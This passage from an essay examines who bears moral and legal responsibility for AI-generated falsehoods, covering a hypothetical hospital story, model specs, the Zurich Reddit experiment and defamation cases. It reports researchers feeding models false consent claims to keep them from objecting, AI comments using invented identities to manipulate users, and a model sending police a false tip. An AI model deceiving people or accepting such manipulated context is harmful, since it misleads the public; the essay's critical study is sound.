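According to Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, the most obvious reply is that whoever deploys an unpredictable machine is responsible for that choice, because they could have decided not to use it even if they might not have foreseen the particular accident. The usual answer is that refusing to use such machines would also mean giving up their benefits, which may include fewer accidents overall. That answer is good for medical diagnosis but less convincing for a news site that publishes machine-written articles unread, because the site could have someone read them and still keep most of the benefit.

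Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that a responsibility gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to a human, there is no gap. If it can't, and a machine is not the sort of thing one can blame, then it was a mistake to demand someone to blame.

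The second half of the dilemma seems hasty. Victims may be wrong to insist on a culprit after an unavoidable accident, but Matthias was worried about harms that become common because people choose to use machines nobody controls. It isn't confused to object to that choice. Tigard is more persuasive when he compares machines to dogs that bite. A dog is unpredictable and cannot be a moral agent, yet people hold its owner to account for the bite and expect the owner to do better in future.

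Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control are not unusual, since people often misjudge the reasons for their own actions. They see the real problem as a lack of mutual vulnerability. Holding people responsible works partly because they are vulnerable to one another, and can feel shame or lose a friend. Software can't, and the people behind it may never meet anyone it has harmed. A hospital can telephone the editor about a newspaper story it objects to, but it may have only a feedback button for a chatbot's answer. Asking the chatbot to explain itself doesn't help much either, because such models often make up explanations for their mistakes, as Vallor and Vierkant note.

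Matthias himself seems to have moved in a similar direction. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he argued that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which is more about those companies' power than about unpredictable machines.

### A hospital scandal written for a class

An example shows how the conditions apply. A teacher preparing a lesson on judging sources asks a chatbot for a realistic news story about a hospital whose managers hid a series of post-surgical infections. The story places the invented hospital in a real town. She types "Invented for a class exercise" at the top and hands the story out.

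A student posts it online without the heading, as a joke. A local news site republishes it. A second company's chatbot finds the article and tells a woman in the town that a hospital there concealed infections. The chatbot doesn't name the hospital, but the town has only one. She cancels her operation, and her condition gets worse.

| Party | Contribution | Control | What they could foresee | Blame |
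|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Requested the story and shared it with a heading | The prompt, the heading and the setting | A student might pass it on | Little |
| Model's developer | Built the model that wrote it | The model's general behaviour, not this story | Some realistic fiction will circulate as fact | Very little |
| Student | Removed the heading and posted the story | Complete | Strangers might believe it | Considerable, less for a young child |
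| News site | Presented the story as news | Complete | An unchecked post may be false | Most |
| Chatbot's operator | Put the claim in front of the patient | Which sources the chatbot uses and how it reports them | The chatbot will sometimes repeat false pages | Some |

The news site deserves the most blame because its readers rely on it to check, and a quick search would have shown that the hospital didn't exist. The student had seen the heading and so knew more than the site did, but a joke among friends carries less authority than a news report. If three other sites had been about to publish the same story, that would not excuse this one.

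The teacher did nearly everything right. A lesson about judging sources needs a story that looks real, and she told her class that this one was made up. But she could easily have made up the town too, and then the patient would have had no reason to think of her own hospital.

The developer could have prevented the harm by building a model that refuses to write realistic news stories. But that model would also have refused novelists, satirists and every other teacher, and the harm also depended on a careless student and a careless site. The chatbot's operator has a weaker defense. Ahdritz and Kleiman had found that several models repeat a claim from fan fiction when no better source contradicts it. An operator who knows of such results should expect this kind of error, even if nobody could have predicted the answer about the hospital. The chatbot could have mentioned that only one site had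 reported the story.

Responsibility here is fragmented, with each party answerable for a different thing. The student had removed a heading, but that does not lessen the site's failure to check. Each party's share of the blame may still seem small compared with what happened to the patient. Whatever their share, all the parties also have a duty to put things right once they learn the truth. The student should delete the post, the site should publish a correction and the operator should stop its chatbot from using the article.

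Suppose the teacher had asked for a story about the town's actual hospital. She would be much more to blame, because she could foresee damage to identifiable people if the story got out, and an invented name would have served the lesson just as well. The developer would be slightly more to blame, since a model can often recognise a real institution and suggest inventing one. The site could no longer expose the story by checking whether the hospital exists, but it would be no less to blame, because it would know whom to call for comment.

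If the teacher had handed out the story with no heading and no explanation, the student might have posted it believing it was true. Most of the student's blame would then move to the teacher. It would stay with the student if the teacher had said aloud that the story was invented, because blame depends on whether the student knew. The site's responsibility would be the same in either case, because it never saw a heading.

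Now suppose the hospital writes to warn the site and the chatbot's operator, and neither does anything for a month. Once they receive the letter, neither can plead ignorance, and both are much more to blame if another patient cancels. The letter doesn't increase their blame for the first patient, who had already cancelled. Under Thompson's test, ignorance is not an excuse if a company arranged it for itself, for example by publishing no address for complaints.

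### What developers tell their models about invention

Developers partly meet their forward-looking duties through the rules they train models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the company's "final authority" on the values it wants its models to have. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, in which Claude puts something forward as true, but not performative assertions, which both sides understand are not Claude's own view. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the examples of playing devil's advocate or another character.

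This is close to Searle's account of fiction as pretended assertion, and it gives a sensible result for the teacher. She knows the story is invented, so a model that writes it for her isn't lying, even if she asks for a story about a real hospital. Any reason to hesitate has to come from concern about harm, not from the rules on honesty.

The distinction between sincere and performative assertions is less helpful once the story leaves the conversation. An assertion is performative because both parties understand that it isn't sincere, and the patient was not one of those parties. When the second chatbot tells her about the infections, its assertion is sincere, so honesty requires it to say how thin the evidence is. The false tip to the Philadelphia police also went wrong when the story left the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

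OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is built around five values, two of which bear on fiction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

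A requested story is again not a lie under that definition of honesty, because the model isn't making a claim about what it knows. But the rule on foreseeable consequences gives a model a reason to suggest an invented hospital instead of a real one, and a stronger reason to refuse if the student asks it to make the story look like a genuine leak. Under a new subsection, "consider context carefully", models should use the conversation and other evidence to work out what people intend. The teacher's mention of a lesson would count in her favour, though anyone can claim to be a teacher.

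It is hard to tell how a model would apply these values in a borderline case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples teach little about difficult requests. The hospital story is difficult in this sense because most of what would make it harmful happens later, and the model has no information about it.

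Usage policies apply to customers, not models. Both companies' 2025 policies banned using their products to deceive people. That would cover a student who used a model to disguise the story as news, but not one who cut off the heading by hand. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, reports that Anthropic's latest update, in force since 12 November 2026, tightens the rules on election targeting. It also bans sustained cruelty towards Claude, with an exception for "dark creative themes", so users may still write a torture scene. The exception concerns how people treat the model and does not permit anyone to pass a dark story off as true.

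### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In the hospital example, the harm comes from a series of lapses, but in an experiment at the University of Zurich, researchers wanted strangers to believe the fiction. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the comments came from dozens of accounts. None disclosed the use of AI.

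Many of the comments used invented identities. Notebookcheck lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some versions of the system also received personal attributes of the people they replied to. The personalised comments changed people's minds 18 per cent of the time. According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings found the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often users marked their view as changed.

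The instructions to the models falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. This seems designed to stop the models from objecting. It also shows a weakness in rules that have a model judge requests by their context, because the person making the request often supplies that context.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project beforehand. The university later said that the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only after it ended, accused the researchers of changing the method after approval. They said the committee had authorised arguments based on values, not ones tailored to individuals. If so, the committee lacked the knowledge that Thompson thinks an overseer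 needs, and the researchers could have supplied it.

The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They had read every comment before posting it, to keep out anything harmful. The ethics commission partly supported them, judging the risks minimal and the insights valuable.

This defence has some merit. Governments and fraudsters could run the same kind of campaign without telling anyone, and a laboratory study with willing participants can't show whether a real community would notice. But the importance of the research alone doesn't establish that the researchers had to do it this way. The moderators pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy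 of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed to it. That method would have answered some of the researchers' questions, though perhaps not all, and no question about persuasion obviously required inventing a rape survivor.

The low risk is not a full defence either. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), compares taking part in a study to providing a service, and says people must know the risks "even if those risks are low". The bixonimania team did at least consult physicians and patients before releasing anything.

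The researchers offered their review of the comments as a safeguard, but it also shows that they were responsible. They chose the method and saw each invented biography before posting it, so they caused the posts, controlled them and knew what they contained. None of the responsibility falls on the machine. The university has a smaller share because researchers could disregard the advice from its review process.

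Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025). Digital Money Box's *Zurich Uni's secret AI experiment manipulated Redditors' opinions* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands. The university issued a formal warning and said it would review such projects more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish, which denied them any benefit from the study but did little for the users who had replied sympathetically to fictional people.

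### Steven Rosenbaum's book

Authors who use AI can also publish made-up material without meaning to deceive anyone. The journalist and film-maker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI affects what people believe, in May 2026. Five days later a reporter from *The New York Times* called to ask for the source of a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The newspaper soon reported on its front page that the book contained quotations invented by AI. Venues cancelled events, and a podcast scrapped a recorded interview.

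Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, now counts 26 faulty quotations. One attributed words to the technology journalist Kara Swisher that she never said. He writes that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and that it "fixed" some quotations. A tool for polishing prose may edit quoted words like any others unless someone instructs it otherwise. Altering a quotation is worse than clumsy editing, because a quotation is a claim that a particular person used those words.

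Many people had a chance to catch the errors. The book has over 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum explains that early hallucinations were easy to spot because they had dead links or false reference numbers. The ones that survived read smoothly. Like the *Chicago Sun-Times* supplement, the book is a small-scale example of the problem of many hands.

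Rosenbaum blames himself rather than his editors for the errors. "I should have caught them," he writes, and adds, "That was my responsibility, and I own it." He meets the conditions for responsibility. He chose the tools and had already seen them make things up, so he could have foreseen more such errors. He was also better placed than any editor to check a quotation against his own notes. He disclosed his use of AI in the acknowledgements, but readers can't tell from a general notice at the back of a book which sentences to doubt, and the notice doesn't correct the invented words attributed to Swisher.

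Elsewhere in the essay he also blames the AI, which he describes as having felt that it knew better, and asks whether hallucinations are part of the business model of companies that prefer charming answers to true ones. Developers may well deserve criticism for releasing tools that alter quotations without warning, but Thompson's treatment of excuses implies that their responsibility would not reduce his. His evidence about the companies is also weak, because he asked ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's position on truth and printed its reply, which itself needs checking.

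He has since done much of what a duty to repair requires. He publicly explained how the errors arose and corrected the book in a new edition. He also texted Swisher to confirm that she had said what he now quotes in the passage about her.

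## Who is legally liable for generated fiction

Steven Rosenbaum accepted responsibility for the invented quotations in his book, but accepting blame does not by itself make someone liable for damages. A person can recover money for a false text only if some legal rule covers both the harm they suffered and the party they want to sue. Most of the rules that courts now apply to language models are much older than the technology, and judges developed several of them in disputes over novels and reference books.

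### When a novel defames a real person

Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone that damages their reputation, and written defamation is called libel. A novel can be libelous even though nobody expects it to be true. The best-known example is the California Court of Appeal's *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979).

The psychologist Paul Bindrim ran a form of group therapy called the Nude Marathon. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell attended one after agreeing in writing not to disclose what happened there. Two months later she signed a contract with the publisher Doubleday, with a $150,000 advance, for the novel that became *Touching*. Its therapist, Dr Simon Herford, runs nude sessions and addresses his patients in obscene language. Bindrim sued, and the jury heard recordings of his real sessions. The novel followed them closely, except that Bindrim had not used the obscenities.

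Doubleday and Mitchell argued that nobody could libel a real person in a book labelled as a novel. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They asked whether a reasonable reader would understand the character to be the real person "acting as described". A label such as "a novel" is therefore evidence of how readers will take a passage, but it doesn't rule out a claim. It may be enough to defeat one when readers can see that the author is imagining events nobody could know about, as in an earlier case over a fictional account of Agatha Christie's disappearance. It didn't protect Doubleday and Mitchell because people who knew Bindrim's work could recognise him and take the swearing as a factual report.

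The third judge, Files, thought this reasoning circular. Bindrim had used Herford's similarities to him as proof that he was the character, and the differences as proof that the book was false. By that logic, a novelist would strengthen the case against her by inventing more. Files also pointed out that other therapists ran similar sessions. His objection is good when a character merely shares someone's profession, but weaker when a novel reproduces particular conversations from a real weekend.

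Sharing a name is not enough to meet the test either. Film Suits' *Zoot Suit Lawsuit* (2020) reproduces a later California decision against Bertha Aguilar, who sued Universal over a film character called Bertha. In England, however, the House of Lords in 1910 upheld an award of £1,750 against the *Sunday Chronicle* to the real Artemus Jones, although the newspaper denied that it had meant him.

Doubleday's liability depended on when it learned of the problem. Before the hardback came out, Mitchell had assured Doubleday that nobody could identify the characters, and an editor who knew libel law had read the manuscript. The judges found no serious fault in that. But Doubleday allowed a paperback after Bindrim's lawyer wrote to say that the character Herford was his client, and the judges held that it then had a duty to investigate. Doubleday owed $50,000 jointly with Mitchell and another $25,000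 in punitive damages. It then sued Mitchell for delivering a libellous book, according to *Stranger Than Fiction* (Goodale, 1980).

### Why a publisher did not pay for a false mushroom guide

False information can also injure people without mentioning anyone. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book.

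The plaintiffs lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Ninth Circuit, 1991). The judges held that product liability, which makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective goods even if they were careful, covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. They feared that authors would stop writing about anything risky if the rule extended to ideas, and accepted that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". They also held that publishers have no duty to check their authors' facts, and refused to require a warning, since a publisher would have to check the text to know what to warn about.

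The plaintiffs' best comparison was to aeronautical charts, which courts had already treated as products. The judges replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use such a tool. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a tool.

That remark leaves room for claims against chatbot companies. A chatbot company's own software composes the answer, so the company is not passing on another firm's finished book. But the answer still consists of words and ideas, which the court wanted to protect. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit in California that raises similar issues. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage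 in the lung arteries.

### Defamation by a chatbot

American courts divide defamation into elements, all of which the claimant has to prove. The details vary by state, but the main ones are:

- **Statement of fact:** the words make a false factual claim that would damage a reputation.
- **Identification:** readers would understand the claim to be about the claimant.
- **Publication:** the words reached at least one other person.
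- **Fault:** the defendant was at least careless about the truth.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered harm, unless the law presumes it.

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in one of the first defamation cases over a chatbot's output. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. He was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

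The court held that ChatGPT's answer did not communicate "actual facts" to Riehl. He had seen its warnings about errors, knew from experience that it made things up, and had worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Goldman (2025) notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such warnings are enough to prevent liability, all lawsuits of this type are pointless. The judgment need not go that far, because Riehl was unusually well informed, unlike a landlord who looks up a tenant and believes the answer.

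Requested fiction is easier to classify. If a teacher asks for a story in which the town's real hospital hides infections, she knows that the model is not reporting facts. A student who posts the story without its heading publishes it anew to people who don't know it is fiction, and the hospital's claim would be against the student and any site that repeated the story.

Identification is seldom in doubt when a user has typed a person's name, so it matters more for invented characters. A real Danielle Everett could not sue over NVIDIA's tutorial merely because she shares the patient's name, but a doctor might have a case if a generated malpractice story matched her name, town and speciality. Even an unnamed hospital could be identifiable if it were the only one in town.

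### Proving that anyone read the answer

Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same story for everyone, a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user. People who discover a falsehood by asking a chatbot about themselves therefore still need evidence that somebody else saw it.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. He listed 22 outputs from its AI tools, which included false allegations of sexual assault and invented criminal convictions. Google argued that he had not identified who received the outputs, but it did not argue that any of them was true.

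On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Two unnamed people had asked Starbuck about claims they had seen, and Google's AI had allegedly generated a reply to him stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was calling its AI a habitual liar while asking the court to believe this number. Adams replied that at this early stage she only had to decide whether the figure could possibly be true.

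Google's objection will be much harder to answer at trial. A chatbot normally cannot see other users' conversations, so it cannot count the false ones, and models readily make up precise numbers. Google's own records would be much better evidence.

### Fault and notice

Under US constitutional law, public figures suing for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice doesn't mean ill will. Private individuals usually need to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

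Walters failed under both standards. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make things up. The court answered that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who called its precautions industry-leading. Goldman sees a problem with relying on industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI mostly sets the standard by which a court would judge it.

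Starbuck's argument about fault is different and resembles Bindrim's case against Doubleday. He says he complained to Google publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs came after those letters. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible could have stopped them but did nothing, a jury might find recklessness. Adams had not seen the letters but allowed the claim to proceed because they might have identified those falsehoods.

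Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a chatbot allegedly incriminating its maker. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The alleged admission seems to be much weaker evidence than the letters, which at least concern what people at Google knew. A model has no reliable memory of why its developers made their choices, and users can often get the answer they want by asking leading questions.

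Notice works best as a basis for liability if the company can act on it. Doubleday could have stopped a paperback. A developer has no simple way to delete one false claim from a model's weights, but it can block an answer before the user sees it. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. He never sued, but by late 2024 users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write his name. This protects Hood, but it also prevents ChatGPT from naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

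### Damage, and where the American cases stand

Walters conceded that the false accusation had caused him no loss, and the court treated this as a further reason to rule against him. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has much better evidence of loss. It alleges that Google's AI Overview showed people a false claim that the state attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had backed out after searching on Google.

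The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) cites one example from the complaint, a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It will need much more evidence than one contract to prove those totals, but it appears not to be a public figure, so it may need to prove only negligence.

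As far as public reports show, no court has decided whether Google defamed Wolf River. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state court. As of 15 November 2026, 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, had found no ruling on the merits and no report of an appeal by Walters.

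Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its AI falsely placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed sum, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias and hallucinations. The settlement left no ruling for other claimants to use.

His case against Google continues, but the July decision does not make a win likely. Walters's case also survived a motion to dismiss, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts, but failed once the court had evidence. Adams distinguished the Walters ruling because it was based on that evidence. She would not assess Google's warnings until she knew what they said and which users had seen them.

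### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A regional court in Munich has gone further than any of these American courts. On 28 May 2026 it held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams. The summaries appeared when someone searched for the companies and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" (UTS, 2026).

Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the judges rejected this defence because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. The judges also relied on how Google's software had assembled the overview. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, it combined material from several websites under headings such as "characteristics of the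 alleged fraud scheme", a structure that none of the sources had. A similar answer appeared on 10 February, after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning.

The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* puts the maximum fine at €250,000 for each violation and Google's share of the legal costs at 80 per cent. Google said it would appeal.

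The Munich ruling does not directly contradict the Georgia one. The publishers wanted an order to stop the claims, which German law grants without proof of fault, whereas Walters wanted damages and had to show that the company had been careless. Riehl had also seen repeated warnings and knew not to believe the answer, while the Munich judges considered an ordinary person who sees a confidently worded summary at the top of a search page. For a small business, an order within months may be worth more than the chance of damages years later.

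### Whether Section 230 protects generated text

A company sued in the United States may have another defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that comes from "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The dispute is over whether a chatbot's answer counts as information from another provider.

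The best argument for protection is that language models draw on text other people wrote to answer a prompt the user chose, much as search engines have long used software to select and rearrange other people's words. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google when an automatic search excerpt ran together parts of two unrelated court cases and seemed to connect a man with a crime against a child, an accusation nobody had written. Supporters argue that if shortening a page in a misleading way is protected, summarising it with a language model should be too. They also fear that without protection only the largest companies could afford to offer chatbots.

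The best argument against Section 230 immunity for AI companies is the statute's definition of a content provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. ChatGPT composed the sentence about Walters, and there was no other author for him to sue. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that generated content would fall outside the law's protection, and the law's two main drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said the same. Bhardwaj (2026) also argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that the companies should answer for the harm their systems cause.

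The strength of each argument depends on where the false part came from. Perplexity's claim that bixonimania affects one person in 90,000 matched a figure in the preprint, so a company could plausibly say that another provider supplied it. Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general. If so, the accusation had no outside source, and Section 230 should not apply. O'Kroley's case is the best precedent for Google, but in that case its software shortened existing text rather than writing a new sentence.

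The law also protects users who pass on other people's content. The California Supreme Court held in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) that a woman was not liable for reposting someone else's article online. A person who shares a chatbot's false story might therefore argue that the chatbot's company was the author. That argument would be less convincing from the student who removed the teacher's heading, because the edit helped make the story misleading.

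The main American rulings so far have not settled whether Section 230 applies to generated text. The Georgia court decided Walters's case on other grounds, and Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case did not include Section 230.

### A company's own chatbot

Customers misled by a chatbot on a business's website can often avoid the difficulties of defamation law. After losing a grandmother in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and read in its reply that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund.

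In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave false information to a customer named Moffatt. Negligent misrepresentation requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false statement, and that the customer lost something by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check the chatbot's answer against another page of the same site. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

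The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is easy to apply elsewhere. The airline had a customer, a fixed policy and complete control over where it used the chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are increasingly making businesses pay when chatbots invent policies to fill gaps.

Air Canada's idea of a separate entity may return in another form. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new legal structure, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. A customer could then sue the firm itself, but would recover little if it had no money or insurance.

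### A false murder conviction and data protection law

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT invented the crimes but correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation, because he had no evidence that anyone else had received the answer. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, whether or not anyone has published it. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model. Fines for breaching the accuracy requirement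 can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The money goes to the state, but people can separately claim compensation for damage.

By then, ChatGPT had gained web search and no longer described Holmen as a murderer. Noyb replied that the false information might still be in the model, and that warning users about mistakes does not make inaccurate data lawful. The accuracy rule fits Holmen's case well, but the error is hard to remedy, because filtering the answers would hide it without removing it from the model. A regulator might reasonably accept a filter if nobody could get ChatGPT to repeat the false claim.

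The GDPR protects only living, identifiable people. It gives Danielle Everett no rights, because she doesn't exist. It would apply to the invented details in her note if someone attached them to a real patient.

### Invented court citations

Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings face penalties even if nobody has lost money or reputation. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and defended the citations after the other side could not find the decisions. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

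In September 2025 a California appeals court imposed a larger penalty, fining a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. England's High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who file false citations could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. One of the filings before the court cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist.

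The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which courts found or suspected that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had passed 500 decisions by November 2025 and has continued to grow. Many of the decisions concern people who represented themselves, and some judges only issued a warning, so the total is not the number of lawyers fined. The database also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

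These cases are simpler than Walters's because one named person has the duty to check and cannot pass it to the chatbot. The penalties have not stopped lawyers from skipping the check, perhaps because checking takes time and those who skip it usually expect not to be caught.

### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

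The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover damage to reputation. Starbuck's distress would count only if it amounted to a recognised medical condition. Wolf River could not recover damages for its lost contracts, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes purely financial loss.

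Liability is less clear when false information leads to a physical injury. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken the same view in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. In its health column, the newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, much as the American judges had decided about the mushroom guide.

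A chatbot's operator could use that decision to argue that a false answer is only information. A patient who delayed treatment because of the chatbot's advice about bixonimania could answer that the software is a product and was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Her argument would be much stronger against a service sold for medical advice than against a general chatbot that told her to see a doctor. It would fail against someone who only posted a generated article about the disease.

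In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier for claimants to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Fault-based claims, including most claims for reputational harm, therefore still depend on national rules.

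### Who pays, and for what

| Rule | Who may have to pay | What it covers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defamation law | Author, publisher or possibly the chatbot's operator | Damage to reputation and resulting losses | Proving fault and that others received the claim |
| German order to stop a false claim | Operator, if it breaks the order; legal costs | Repetition of the claim | The Munich ruling is open to appeal |
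| Negligent misrepresentation | Business whose chatbot misinformed a customer | Financial loss from relying on the answer | Needs a relationship such as airline and customer |
| GDPR accuracy rule | Company that controls the data | False data about a living person | Correcting a trained model |
| Court sanctions | Lawyer or litigant who filed the citation | Misuse of the court process | Someone has to notice |
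| EU product liability | Software's manufacturer | Injury, property damage and lost data | Deciding whether an answer is a product or information |
| US claims over a book's contents | Rarely the publisher | Injury from following false advice | No duty to check the author's facts |

Most of these rules require a claimant, so they don't cover falsehoods that harm nobody in particular. Viewers of True Crime Case Files believed in a murder in Littleton that never happened, but the victim and killer were invented, so neither could sue. The public also cannot sue over a general loss of trust in documentaries or opinion polls. Relatives usually cannot sue for defamation of a dead person, even if a generated story accuses a real murder victim of a crime.

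The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows another gap in the law. Laws against false reports generally punish people who know the report is untrue. The model was not a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it, so an ordinary false-report charge would have no obvious defendant.

The law covers some harms in theory, but they are too small to pursue or too hard to trace. Few people would go to a tribunal for C$812, and many losses from false answers are smaller. A patient harmed by a risk calculator trained on invented records could have a valid product claim, but she would first have to find out that the records were invented, and even the developer may not know that.

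## How to record that a text was generated or invented

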